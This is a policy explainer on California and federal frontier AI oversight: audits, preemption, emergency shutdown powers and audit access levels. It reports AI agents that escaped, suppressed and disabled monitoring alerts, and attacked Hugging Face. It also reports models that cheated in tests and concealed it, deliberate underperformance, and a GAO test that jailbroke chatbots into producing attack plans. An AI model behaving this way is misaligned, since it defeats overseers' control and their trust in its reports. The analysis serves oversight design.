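Newsom has little time left. All unfinished bills lapsed when the old legislature's term ended on November 30. The new legislature meets only once before January, for a short organizing session on December 7, and Becerra takes office on January 4. The legislative expert Chris Micheli therefore thought a special session in December unlikely, in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

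On December 1 Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for laws that haven't yet passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. An executive order can prepare agencies to license reviewers, but it can't require Larkfield to hire one.

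Wiblin explains that an ordinary California law passed in 2027, even early in the year, would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately by a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats have that many seats, but a few reluctant members could then demand a weaker bill. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

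### What the federal bill would do to state laws

California's plans also depend on Congress, which could preempt (override) state law. The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could presumably continue if it rests on general law.

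The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws already in force. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, so it can keep enforcing them. But the bill bans states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it is also meant to cover existing ones. Trahan's office has said that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena. On that reading, the bill would end Illinois's audit requirement and prevent California from making labs hire IVOs.

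The ban would also apply to more developers than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, including companies too small for a federal audit. States therefore could not require Tessel to hire an auditor, even though it would have no federal one.

California's proposed shutdown power and its cap on automated research might survive, because neither clearly falls into the three areas. Baseline safety standards might too. But if California could set standards but not require outsiders to verify them, it would have to rely on what labs reported voluntarily, or on lawsuits after something went wrong.

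#### The gap before federal rules begin

The preemption section has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, and courts accepted the sponsors' reading, California could no longer penalize Larkfield for breaking its framework. The federal duty to follow a framework wouldn't begin for another year. Larkfield would probably keep its framework online, but for that year it could ignore the 95 percent mark without breaking any frontier AI law in the United States.

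Most incident reports could also stop for almost six months while the Commerce Department set up a way to receive them. The gap for audits would be shorter. Illinois's audit duty would have begun on January 1, 2028, and the federal one would begin two months later.

These dates assume the department works on time. If it were slow to set up incident reporting or license IVOs, the bill would not give the states their powers back. Funding could also be a problem. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the department's AI testing center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and the center now has about a tenth of that. An administration that disliked the law could also delay the IVO system by licensing no IVOs.

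Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case, since state laws already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident and more states could add their own. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the June draft, argued in a statement quoted by FedScoop that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. A working federal IVO system would also examine the largest labs more thoroughly than any state now does, so people who want more scrutiny might accept preemption in return.

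But they would be giving up existing laws for a system that might not work. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. It could also end preemption automatically if the federal system is not set up. The June draft would have preempted state laws on building AI models for only three years unless Congress renewed the provision, but the FRONTIER Act has no time limit. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states can add to, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

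### Who supports compulsory review?

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits but may not accept the whole bill, and Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure and third-party auditing among both the large developers and safety advocates. The labs' support is evidence that they think they could tolerate audits. But a lab can favour audits in principle and still lobby for an easier standard, a friendlier reviewer or the end of state laws.

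The White House has preferred voluntary agreements, and President Trump has shown little interest in requiring outside review by law. He has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

Some supporters of the federal bill want it to do more. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, praised the bill for licensing competing reviewers instead of writing a single test into law. But it asked for government powers to make labs fix problems early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. A Los Angeles Times columnist called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet, but doubted that it would entirely please either safety advocates or technology companies (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

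Some critics think California's plan is too cautious. The report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately" on automated AI research. AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls for the cap now, on the grounds that it may be too late to act once the danger is clear. Companies might object that the plan goes too far, and Wiblin expects anyone who sues to argue that it violates free speech, regulates business outside California or allows shutdowns without due process.

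Nearly 30 countries have also endorsed compulsory audits in a joint statement, and the news site News From The States groups them with California. The statement doesn't oblige labs to admit auditors. Each country would still have to pass its own law, as Australia has promised to do.

### The bill's chances in the new Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and said Congress could combine it with the other AI bills and vote on them in December. Congress hadn't passed it by early December. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so a member would have to reintroduce it.

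According to Saxena, the June draft would have preempted state laws on more than catastrophic risk, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. If negotiators restore that broader preemption in a combined bill, states would give up more authority in return for the same federal reviews.

The new Democratic majorities will probably be less willing to override state laws. Based on what he has heard in Washington, Wiblin thinks the current Congress won't pass preemption and the next will struggle to find the votes for it. He doesn't name his sources and he favours California's plan, but his view fits the election result. Democrats may still be unable to pass compulsory review without preemption, because many Republicans want a single national rulebook in exchange for new duties. If the president vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds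 of both houses.

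## What standard should a lab be held to, and what should follow if it fails?

A compulsory review achieves little if the lab sets an easy test or can ignore a bad result. Illinois auditors will check whether a lab follows its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, reviewers of the largest labs would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and California officials want the state to set a minimum standard for everyone the law covers. The consequences of failing also differ. Under the federal bill, Larkfield could fail its reviewer's assessment, release the model anyway and owe no fine.

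### One model, three standards

Suppose Larkfield accepts the outside testers' finding that its filters stop only 80 percent of attempts, not the promised 95. It lowers its target to 75 percent instead of improving the filters. It publishes the new framework and explains that stricter filters were blocking medical researchers. Then it records the 80 percent result, gets the head of safety's signature and releases the model.

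A compliance auditor would find that Larkfield did everything in the right order and beat its own mark by five points, so Larkfield would pass even if the auditor disliked the new mark.

An adequacy assessor would also consider attackers who keep trying. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting past these filters at least once, so Larkfield fails the assessment.

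Whether Larkfield would pass a government baseline depends on what officials wrote. If they required filters that stop 99 percent of attempts and a ban on any account after three blocked requests, Larkfield would fail, and its engineers would have known that before they started. But a lab that met both requirements could still be unsafe if attackers spread their attempts across a hundred accounts. The baseline would not cover this until officials rewrote it, whereas an adequacy assessor could object at once.

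There is therefore a good case for treating a baseline as a minimum and letting reviewers ask for more. California's plan would allow both, because IVOs would design the tests for the state's standards. Those standards would refer to national and international ones, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks might not provide such a baseline. They must mostly address how a lab identifies and handles risk, so the Commerce Department could satisfy the bill without setting any figure like 99 percent.

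### When a lab rewrites its own standard

Labs also change their promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a comprehensive rewrite of the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

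Anthropic's reason was competition, which is a serious concern because a lab that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals and leave the public no safer. But a promise that lapses when a competitor is close protects people least when competition is most intense, which is also when a lab is most tempted to skip precautions. An auditor checking compliance with the new policy couldn't fault Anthropic for continuing in those circumstances.

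Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let a lab weaken its framework if it published a justification, though the new version would still have to meet the department's minimum requirements.

Supporters of self-set standards can point out that a lab's engineers usually know its models best. If attackers find a new way past the filters, the engineers can write a new test that week, while a legislature might take a year to respond. Labs can also try different safeguards, and lawmakers can later copy the ones that work.

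This is a good argument for letting labs help design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose the pass mark, because knowing how to measure a risk doesn't entitle a company to decide how much of it other people should bear. A government can set the result it wants and let the lab choose how to achieve it. It can also make reviewers keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require anyone applying for an IVO licence to explain how their methods will keep pace with new models.

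An outside standard would also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. If every competitor had to stop at the same point, a lab would lose less by stopping. But the standard would bind only the competitors that the law covers, so a foreign lab or a company like Tessel, which falls below the federal revenue threshold, could still pull ahead.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sets an unusual standard for its adequacy assessment. A lab's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The reviewer must consider the size and probability of both.

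For Larkfield's model, the reviewer would need to estimate the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe, the likely number of deaths, and the value of all the model's benefits. The reviewer would then have to weigh the risk of those deaths against the dollar value of the benefits.

Suppose two competent reviewers both expect the model to produce $20 billion in benefits over the next year. Both think the main danger is an engineered disease that would kill 100,000 people, and both count each death as a loss of $10 million, so the disease would cost $1 trillion. They differ only on how likely the disease is.

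| | Chance of the attack | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Pass |
| Second reviewer | 1 in 20 | $50 billion | $20 billion | Fail |

The model passes if the chance is below 2 percent and fails if it is above. One reviewer might think most novices would fail in the laboratory however good their instructions were, while another might think the model can talk them through their mistakes. Because no one has carried out such an attack with an AI model's help, the record can't show which reviewer is right.

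The reviewers could also disagree about the benefits. If customers could do almost the same things with a rival's model, Larkfield's might add only $500 million, and then the first reviewer would fail it too. The bill doesn't settle whether to count a model's total benefits or only what it adds. When counting risks, it excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is another AI model. Larkfield therefore couldn't use this exclusion for dangerous answers just because a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

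The test has some odd results even when reviewers agree:

- A more lucrative model may pose more danger. If the benefits doubled to $40 billion, the model could pass with a 4 percent chance of killing 100,000 people.
- The reviewer counts every benefit but only catastrophic risks. A series of accidents that killed 40 people each would not count against the model, because each would fall below the bill's threshold.
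- The lab doesn't have to take cheap precautions once it passes. On the first reviewer's figures, Larkfield would pass even if it could halve the risk for $10 million.

The benefits and the danger may also fall on different people. Larkfield's shareholders and customers would share much of the $20 billion, while a disease could kill people who had never used the model.

Still, any standard that allows powerful models accepts some risk, and this one at least requires reviewers to weigh it openly. A model that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software might also prevent catastrophes, and a test that ignored benefits would not count that. The Commerce Department could reduce the disagreement through its rules on assessments, for example by specifying what period reviewers consider and how they count benefits. It could also try to set a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of benefits,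 but a lab might challenge that in court because it departs from the bill's definition. Without such rules, the result could depend heavily on which IVO Larkfield hired.

### What could follow a bad result

The table lists the possible consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The IVO sends it to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time | The IVO sends regulators its unredacted findings |
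| Publication with redactions | The lab publishes a redacted report within 30 days, and the department can review the redactions | SB 53 already makes large labs publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Corrective action | The IVO recommends it, and the lab decides how to respond | Labs would have to meet the state's standards |
| Fines | Federal or participating state attorneys general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, but failing the assessment isn't a listed violation | SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation; legislators would set the penalties for missing the new standards |
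| Blocked release | No general power outside an emergency | Legislators would have to decide whether a failed test delays a release |
| Emergency shutdown | The Secretary of Commerce can order it | State officials could order it |

Under the federal bill, most of the pressure on a lab that fails would come from reporting requirements and publicity. Suppose Larkfield's IVO reports on March 1 that the filters are inadequate and recommends a 99 percent mark and a ban on accounts that keep trying. By March 15, Larkfield must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. It replies that it will ban the accounts but keep the 75 percent mark. The IVO has until March 22 to give its opinion, and it concludes that this isn't enough. By March 31, Larkfield must send that opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

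At that point Larkfield has done everything the bill clearly requires. The U.S. House text allows fines if a very large lab doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access or misleads the department about its response. It doesn't list failing the assessment or rejecting the advice as grounds for a fine. Larkfield could owe up to $365 million for shutting its IVO out for a year, but it might owe nothing if it let the IVO in and ignored its findings.

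The department might be able to close this gap. Its rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might let it order labs to fix problems. But the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may refer only to them, and the bill lists no fine for breaking those rules. Congress could settle the question by making it a violation to ignore a necessary correction without offering an equally good one.

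The assessment could still influence Larkfield. Hospitals and banks might not want to buy a model that an official reviewer had called inadequate, and the report might help someone who later sued. But this pressure depends on what the public can read, and Larkfield can redact details of its safeguards. If an attorney general thinks it has removed too much, the department must review the redactions within 30 days.

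### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a lab's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but the Secretary could also act without an IVO. This power would cover every frontier developer, so Tessel could receive an emergency order even though the bill would never require an outsider to review its models.

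The Secretary would normally have to give the lab notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger was too urgent for this, the Secretary could act first and explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The lab could ask for an expedited hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The government would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time.

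Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face ten years in prison. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so Larkfield couldn't escape an order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

Courts would have a limited role. A lab could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore block a launch for 45 days and then let the order lapse without a judge ever considering whether there had been enough evidence.

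California's proposal would give labs quicker access to a judge. According to UA.News, officials could order a lab to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the lab could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. If Larkfield's model was dangerous only when it had internet access, officials might have to cut off that access and leave the rest of the service running. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order.

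CalMatters describes the power more narrowly, as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If legislators required a refusal first, officials might have to wait for Larkfield to answer while its model attacked a power company. Without that requirement, the state could step in while Larkfield's own engineers were already shutting the model down.

An order also has little value if the lab can't carry it out. The Governor of California says companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. According to the state's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Without working monitoring, a lab may not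 know which agents to stop.

### Should a failed review block a release?

People who want a power to block releases argue that audits change little without one, and Larkfield's case supports them. The auditor passes it and the IVO fails it, but customers get the same model on the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, Newsom's plan aims in part to ensure that auditors assess risk accurately instead of engaging in "regulatory theater". But even an accurate assessment could have little effect if the lab were free to ignore it.

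Officials can shut down a service that runs on Larkfield's computers, but they can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. For such a model, the last chance to prevent harm may be when the lab decides whether to release it.

The federal bill might allow a release to be blocked in one case short of an emergency, when the release would violate the lab's own framework. Large labs would have to comply with their frameworks, and the attorney general could ask a court to order them to do so. If Larkfield had kept its 95 percent mark and its promise to hold the release, a judge could perhaps have enforced that promise under the bill. Because Larkfield lowered the mark to 75 percent, it would also have avoided such an order. Like the state laws, the bill would give labs a reason to promise less.

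The three main objections to a wider power are error, delay and political misuse. Error is hard to avoid, since the two reviewers above disagreed about only one number and still reached opposite results. Delay can also be expensive. If Larkfield's model really would produce $20 billion in benefits a year, a two-month delay would cost about $3.3 billion, and some of that loss might be in medical research or security repairs.

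Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and the White House has publicly feuded with Anthropic. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the Secretary could argue that many powerful models present one today. Under the same wording, a Secretary could ignore a favored lab's failed assessment or stop a competitor's launch. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if the department had published methods for preparing one.

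The bill has some protections against this. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any attempt to get around it.

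These objections are good reasons to limit the power, but not to give labs the final decision every time. Congress could make a failed assessment automatically delay a model's release for perhaps 30 days, during which the lab could ask a judge or a second IVO to review the finding. A mistaken finding would then delay the release by a few weeks, and the hold would be based on the reviewer's published reasons rather than a politician's decision. The hold should apply only to new releases and serious changes, because shutting down a model that hospitals already rely on could itself do harm.

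Even a well-designed hold on public releases wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running on experimental models during testing. Officials would have needed power over development or internal use, which the federal emergency order would provide.

### Suing after the harm

Governments can also leave labs free to act and hold them liable for the damage they cause, an approach California is now trying. Liability requires no licensed reviewers or agreed tests, and general laws apply to small companies as well as large ones.

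On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

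OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

The two legal claims resemble two of the standards for reviewing labs. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta argues partly that OpenAI didn't do what it said it did, which a compliance auditor might also check. The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, so a judge may have to make a comparison similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The judge would have an advantage over an IVO because the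 attack has already happened and both sides can present evidence about it.

The penalties may not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but these may be hard to calculate for experiments on models that weren't for sale. An order to change how the company tests its models could matter much more than the money.

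Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, it weakens the case for relying on lawsuits alone, since the state has had to fight for records that an embedded reviewer might have seen in July. A regular assessment would also record what the lab knew and when, which a court could later use.

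Liability's greatest weakness is that it comes after the harm. Hugging Face survived the attack and could be compensated. If a lab's model helped someone kill 100,000 people, the damages could exceed everything the company owned, and no payment could undo the deaths. A lab that expects to go bankrupt in any such disaster has little financial reason to care whether the disaster kills a thousand people or a million. Lawsuits are better suited to the smaller incidents that the frontier laws mostly don't cover.

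## What must reviewers be able to see, and when?

How much a reviewer needs to see depends on the claim they are checking. Anyone with an account can test whether Larkfield's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but they can't tell from the chatbot whether Larkfield is hiding a more dangerous model or whether its managers overruled the head of safety. Timing matters too, because a lab can change a model the day after the reviewers leave.

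### What outsiders can learn without permission

Black-box access, in which a reviewer only sends inputs and reads outputs, is enough to check the claim that a chatbot on sale refuses to help with an attack. Reviewers can't verify this claim from published documents. Because the chatbot is on sale, they can test it without the lab's consent.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran such a test in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers of the four chatbots didn't know about it. Investigators gave each chatbot one scenario, a mass-casualty attack for two of them and an attack on the electrical grid for the other two. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out the attack, each in less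 than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators got past them each time. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons among the chatbots, according to MeriTalk (2026). One success per chatbot shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. The plans also contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions misplaced roads and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

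Anthropic also objected that GAO hadn't measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could do without them. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The objection is fair and limits what GAO can claim about speed, but it doesn't affect the finding that all four products gave answers their safeguards should have blocked.

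GAO couldn't answer some questions from outside the companies. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and IBTimes UK reports that GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. The companies' own records might have shown which. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that its moderation varies by account type and that GAO's paid US accounts posed less risk than free or foreign ones. GAO couldn't use its paid US accounts to check how Grok treats free or foreign accounts.

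OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the new model generally refused more often and gave safer answers. GAO didn't verify this, so the newest evidence about ChatGPT is OpenAI's own report.

Still, the companies couldn't choose the date, narrow the questions or remove passages from the report. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who requested the test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, told FedScoop she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. Covert tests would help check reviewers as well as labs. If Larkfield's hired auditor praised its filters and GAO got past them in an afternoon, officials would have reason to question the audit.

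### What deeper access adds

GAO could get past safeguards but couldn't switch them off. When a chatbot refuses to answer, an outsider can't tell whether the filters worked or the model lacked the knowledge. This matters if a thief copies the weights and runs the model without filters. A **version with its safeguards removed** lets a reviewer check a claim such as "this model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon even if every filter failed".

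According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and access to its internal monitoring models during testing of GPT-5 in 2025. A reviewer with all three can find out which layer of protection stops an attack and what happens when that layer fails.

A lab's claim that its model performed as well as it could in tests is harder to check, because some models may underperform on purpose, and their answers can look just like those of a model that lacks the ability. **Reasoning traces**, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, may reveal this, but they can also mislead. CyberScoop reports that when the UK institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, all five tried to cheat. They often didn't mention it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

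A reviewer may therefore need access to **model internals**, which include the weights and the signals inside the model as it runs. With that access, the reviewer can look for signs of an ability that the model isn't showing, or train the model further to see whether the ability appears. The reviewer can't do either with only the model's answers and reasoning traces.

**Training records** help a reviewer check the claim that "the model we gave you is the most capable one we have trained". The reviewer can add up the computing power that Larkfield's known projects used and compare the total with what its machines could have supplied. A large gap might mean that Larkfield had trained another model in secret, or that it didn't know what its own machines were doing, which would also worry a reviewer. Studying the model Larkfield handed over wouldn't reveal the gap.

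Finally, **staff, systems and company documents** let a reviewer check the claim that "our head of safety could have stopped the release". Larkfield's framework may formally give her that power. Meeting notes might show that managers had announced the launch before she saw the test results, and her deputies might explain in private that nobody had ever used the power. Access to the company's systems would let the reviewer see whether managers could approve a launch without her signature.

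### Why examine the whole company?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, counts an outside check of a lab's claims and practices as an audit only if the auditors have deep, secure access to information that isn't public. GAO's covert test, however useful, wasn't an audit by this definition.

They want auditors to treat the company as the main subject, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's overall risk. They call this an "abstraction error". Larkfield could cause one in several ways:

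- It shows auditors its well-behaved public chatbot while a business customer uses a version with weaker filters.
- It changes its filters, or connects the model to a new tool, a week after the audit.
- It builds a model that is safe in a chat window into an agent that can run code for days without supervision.
- It protects its public service well but leaves the weights on a poorly guarded research server.

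The last danger isn't hypothetical. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, auditors would study a lab's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Evidence about governance also helps them decide how far to trust the other evidence. If staff say that managers rewrite test reports before the board reads them, auditors should rerun the tests instead of relying on the reports.

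This approach takes more time and exposes more secrets, and it isn't always necessary. A hospital that wants to know whether one product leaks patient records doesn't need an inquiry into the whole lab. The paper allows for narrower audits as long as auditors explain how their findings relate to the lab as a whole. But most frontier AI laws and bills deal with a company's conduct, including its security and internal use of models, so a test of one model can't establish whether Larkfield complies with them.

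### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the lab is. An auditor could be highly confident that Larkfield's safeguards are very poor. Each level in the table includes the access given at the levels below it, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Added access | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
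| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, reasoning traces, filters that auditors can switch off, and some company documents | Auditors can find glaring problems but take many company statements on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, at least | Some model internals, samples of training and test records, safety documents and interviews across several teams | Auditors can catch negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
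| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Conclusions are very likely to be true, and auditors can catch most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Conclusions hold even if a well-funded lab is trying to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

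At AAL-1, auditors might report that they tried for three weeks and couldn't get useful help with a biological weapon from the model. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of Larkfield's tests and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using. If Larkfield had reached its 97 percent figure by counting only easy attempts, the auditors would have a good chance of finding out.

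An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous information about Larkfield's major training runs and releases. But if Larkfield secretly altered the monitoring tools, the auditor might believe false data. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control verification, is meant to rule this out. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need it to verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

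The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and most outside evaluators get much less access than it requires. Its examples of early AAL-1 audits include METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Three of the paper's authors work for METR, so they aren't neutral judges, though the lowest level is not a flattering rating for their own organization's work. METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face attack drew on internal records and interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but was much shorter than such an audit.

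The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Cost is a poor reason for these companies to stop at AAL-1. Even Tessel, with its small revenue, spends $5 billion on AI over three years, and a $1 million audit would be 0.02 percent of that.

AAL-4 isn't feasible yet, mainly because auditors can't be sure that a lab has shown them everything. Someone could disable a safety feature with a small change to the code or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. To rule this out, auditors would need logs that nobody can secretly alter, hardware that reliably reports what it has run, and constant monitoring of every system that matters, all without exposing the lab's secrets. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and it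 calls both dates uncertain. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of cheating.

### Before release, at intervals or all the time?

A review before release offers the best chance of preventing harm to the public, since Larkfield can still fix the model or withhold it. But reviewers have limited time before the launch date, and Larkfield may still be adjusting the model, so reviewers need to confirm that customers receive the version they tested.

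A duty that applied only at release would also miss models that a lab uses internally. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that may not prioritize outside customers. If the company never released a model, a release-only law would never require a review of its work, however dangerous.

Later changes can also escape such a duty. Larkfield can loosen a filter, give an old model internet access or send some customers' requests to a different model without launching anything new. An agent that can place orders and send emails may be far more dangerous than the chatbot that reviewers approved, even if the weights are identical.

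The FRONTIER Act's rules on transparency reports partly allow for this. A lab would have to publish a new report for a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples in the U.S. House of Representatives text include new features and the release of a model's weights. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria, which would determine whether a looser filter counts. The bill would also let a lab postpone the public report when it gives a model to a customer confidentially for security reasons, as long as officials receive the report on time.

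Reviews at fixed intervals suit things that change slowly, such as a lab's governance, security and safety culture. They are less useful for filters that engineers adjust every week. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can also clean up problems before they arrive.

Continuous review can catch the weekly changes. Software could alert the reviewer when Larkfield's filter settings change, and an embedded evaluator could ask the engineers why. But continuous review gives outsiders more access to sensitive systems, and someone has to work out which alerts matter.

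Combining all three makes sense. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after events such as a release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. They also want each approval to list the conditions it depends on. If an auditor approved Larkfield's model because the company bans accounts after three blocked requests, dropping the ban would suspend or downgrade the approval until the auditor had reviewed the model again.

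The main difficulty is deciding which changes are important enough to suspend an approval, and experts haven't agreed on a threshold. If every small change did, Larkfield might delay security repairs to keep its certificate. If only large changes counted, it could loosen its filters by one percentage point a month and never trigger a review. Comparing each new version with the one auditors last examined, rather than with the previous month's, would largely prevent this.

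### Can a lab open up without giving away its secrets?

Labs have good reasons to be careful about access. Each reviewer who can reach the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. A firm that audits several labs might carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Privacy laws restrict who may see some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from other material. Some safety evidence, such as the questions and answers in a test about biological weapons, is itself dangerous.

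Most of these objections concern how reviewers see the evidence, not whether they should see it. Reviewers can read sensitive documents at the lab's offices, on devices the lab has secured. They can also study a model's internals on the lab's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Non-disclosure agreements can make reviewers liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish reviewers who mishandle what they saw.

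Companies already use similar methods when they consider a merger. Their advisers examine a competitor's secrets in a "clean room", a separate physical or digital space, and a "clean team" that sees them stays out of decisions where this knowledge could create a conflict of interest. A lab audit could also divide the evidence, so that the biologists never saw the security plans. But this might bring back the abstraction errors, with each specialist finding their own part fine. At least one lead auditor would need to see how the parts fit together.

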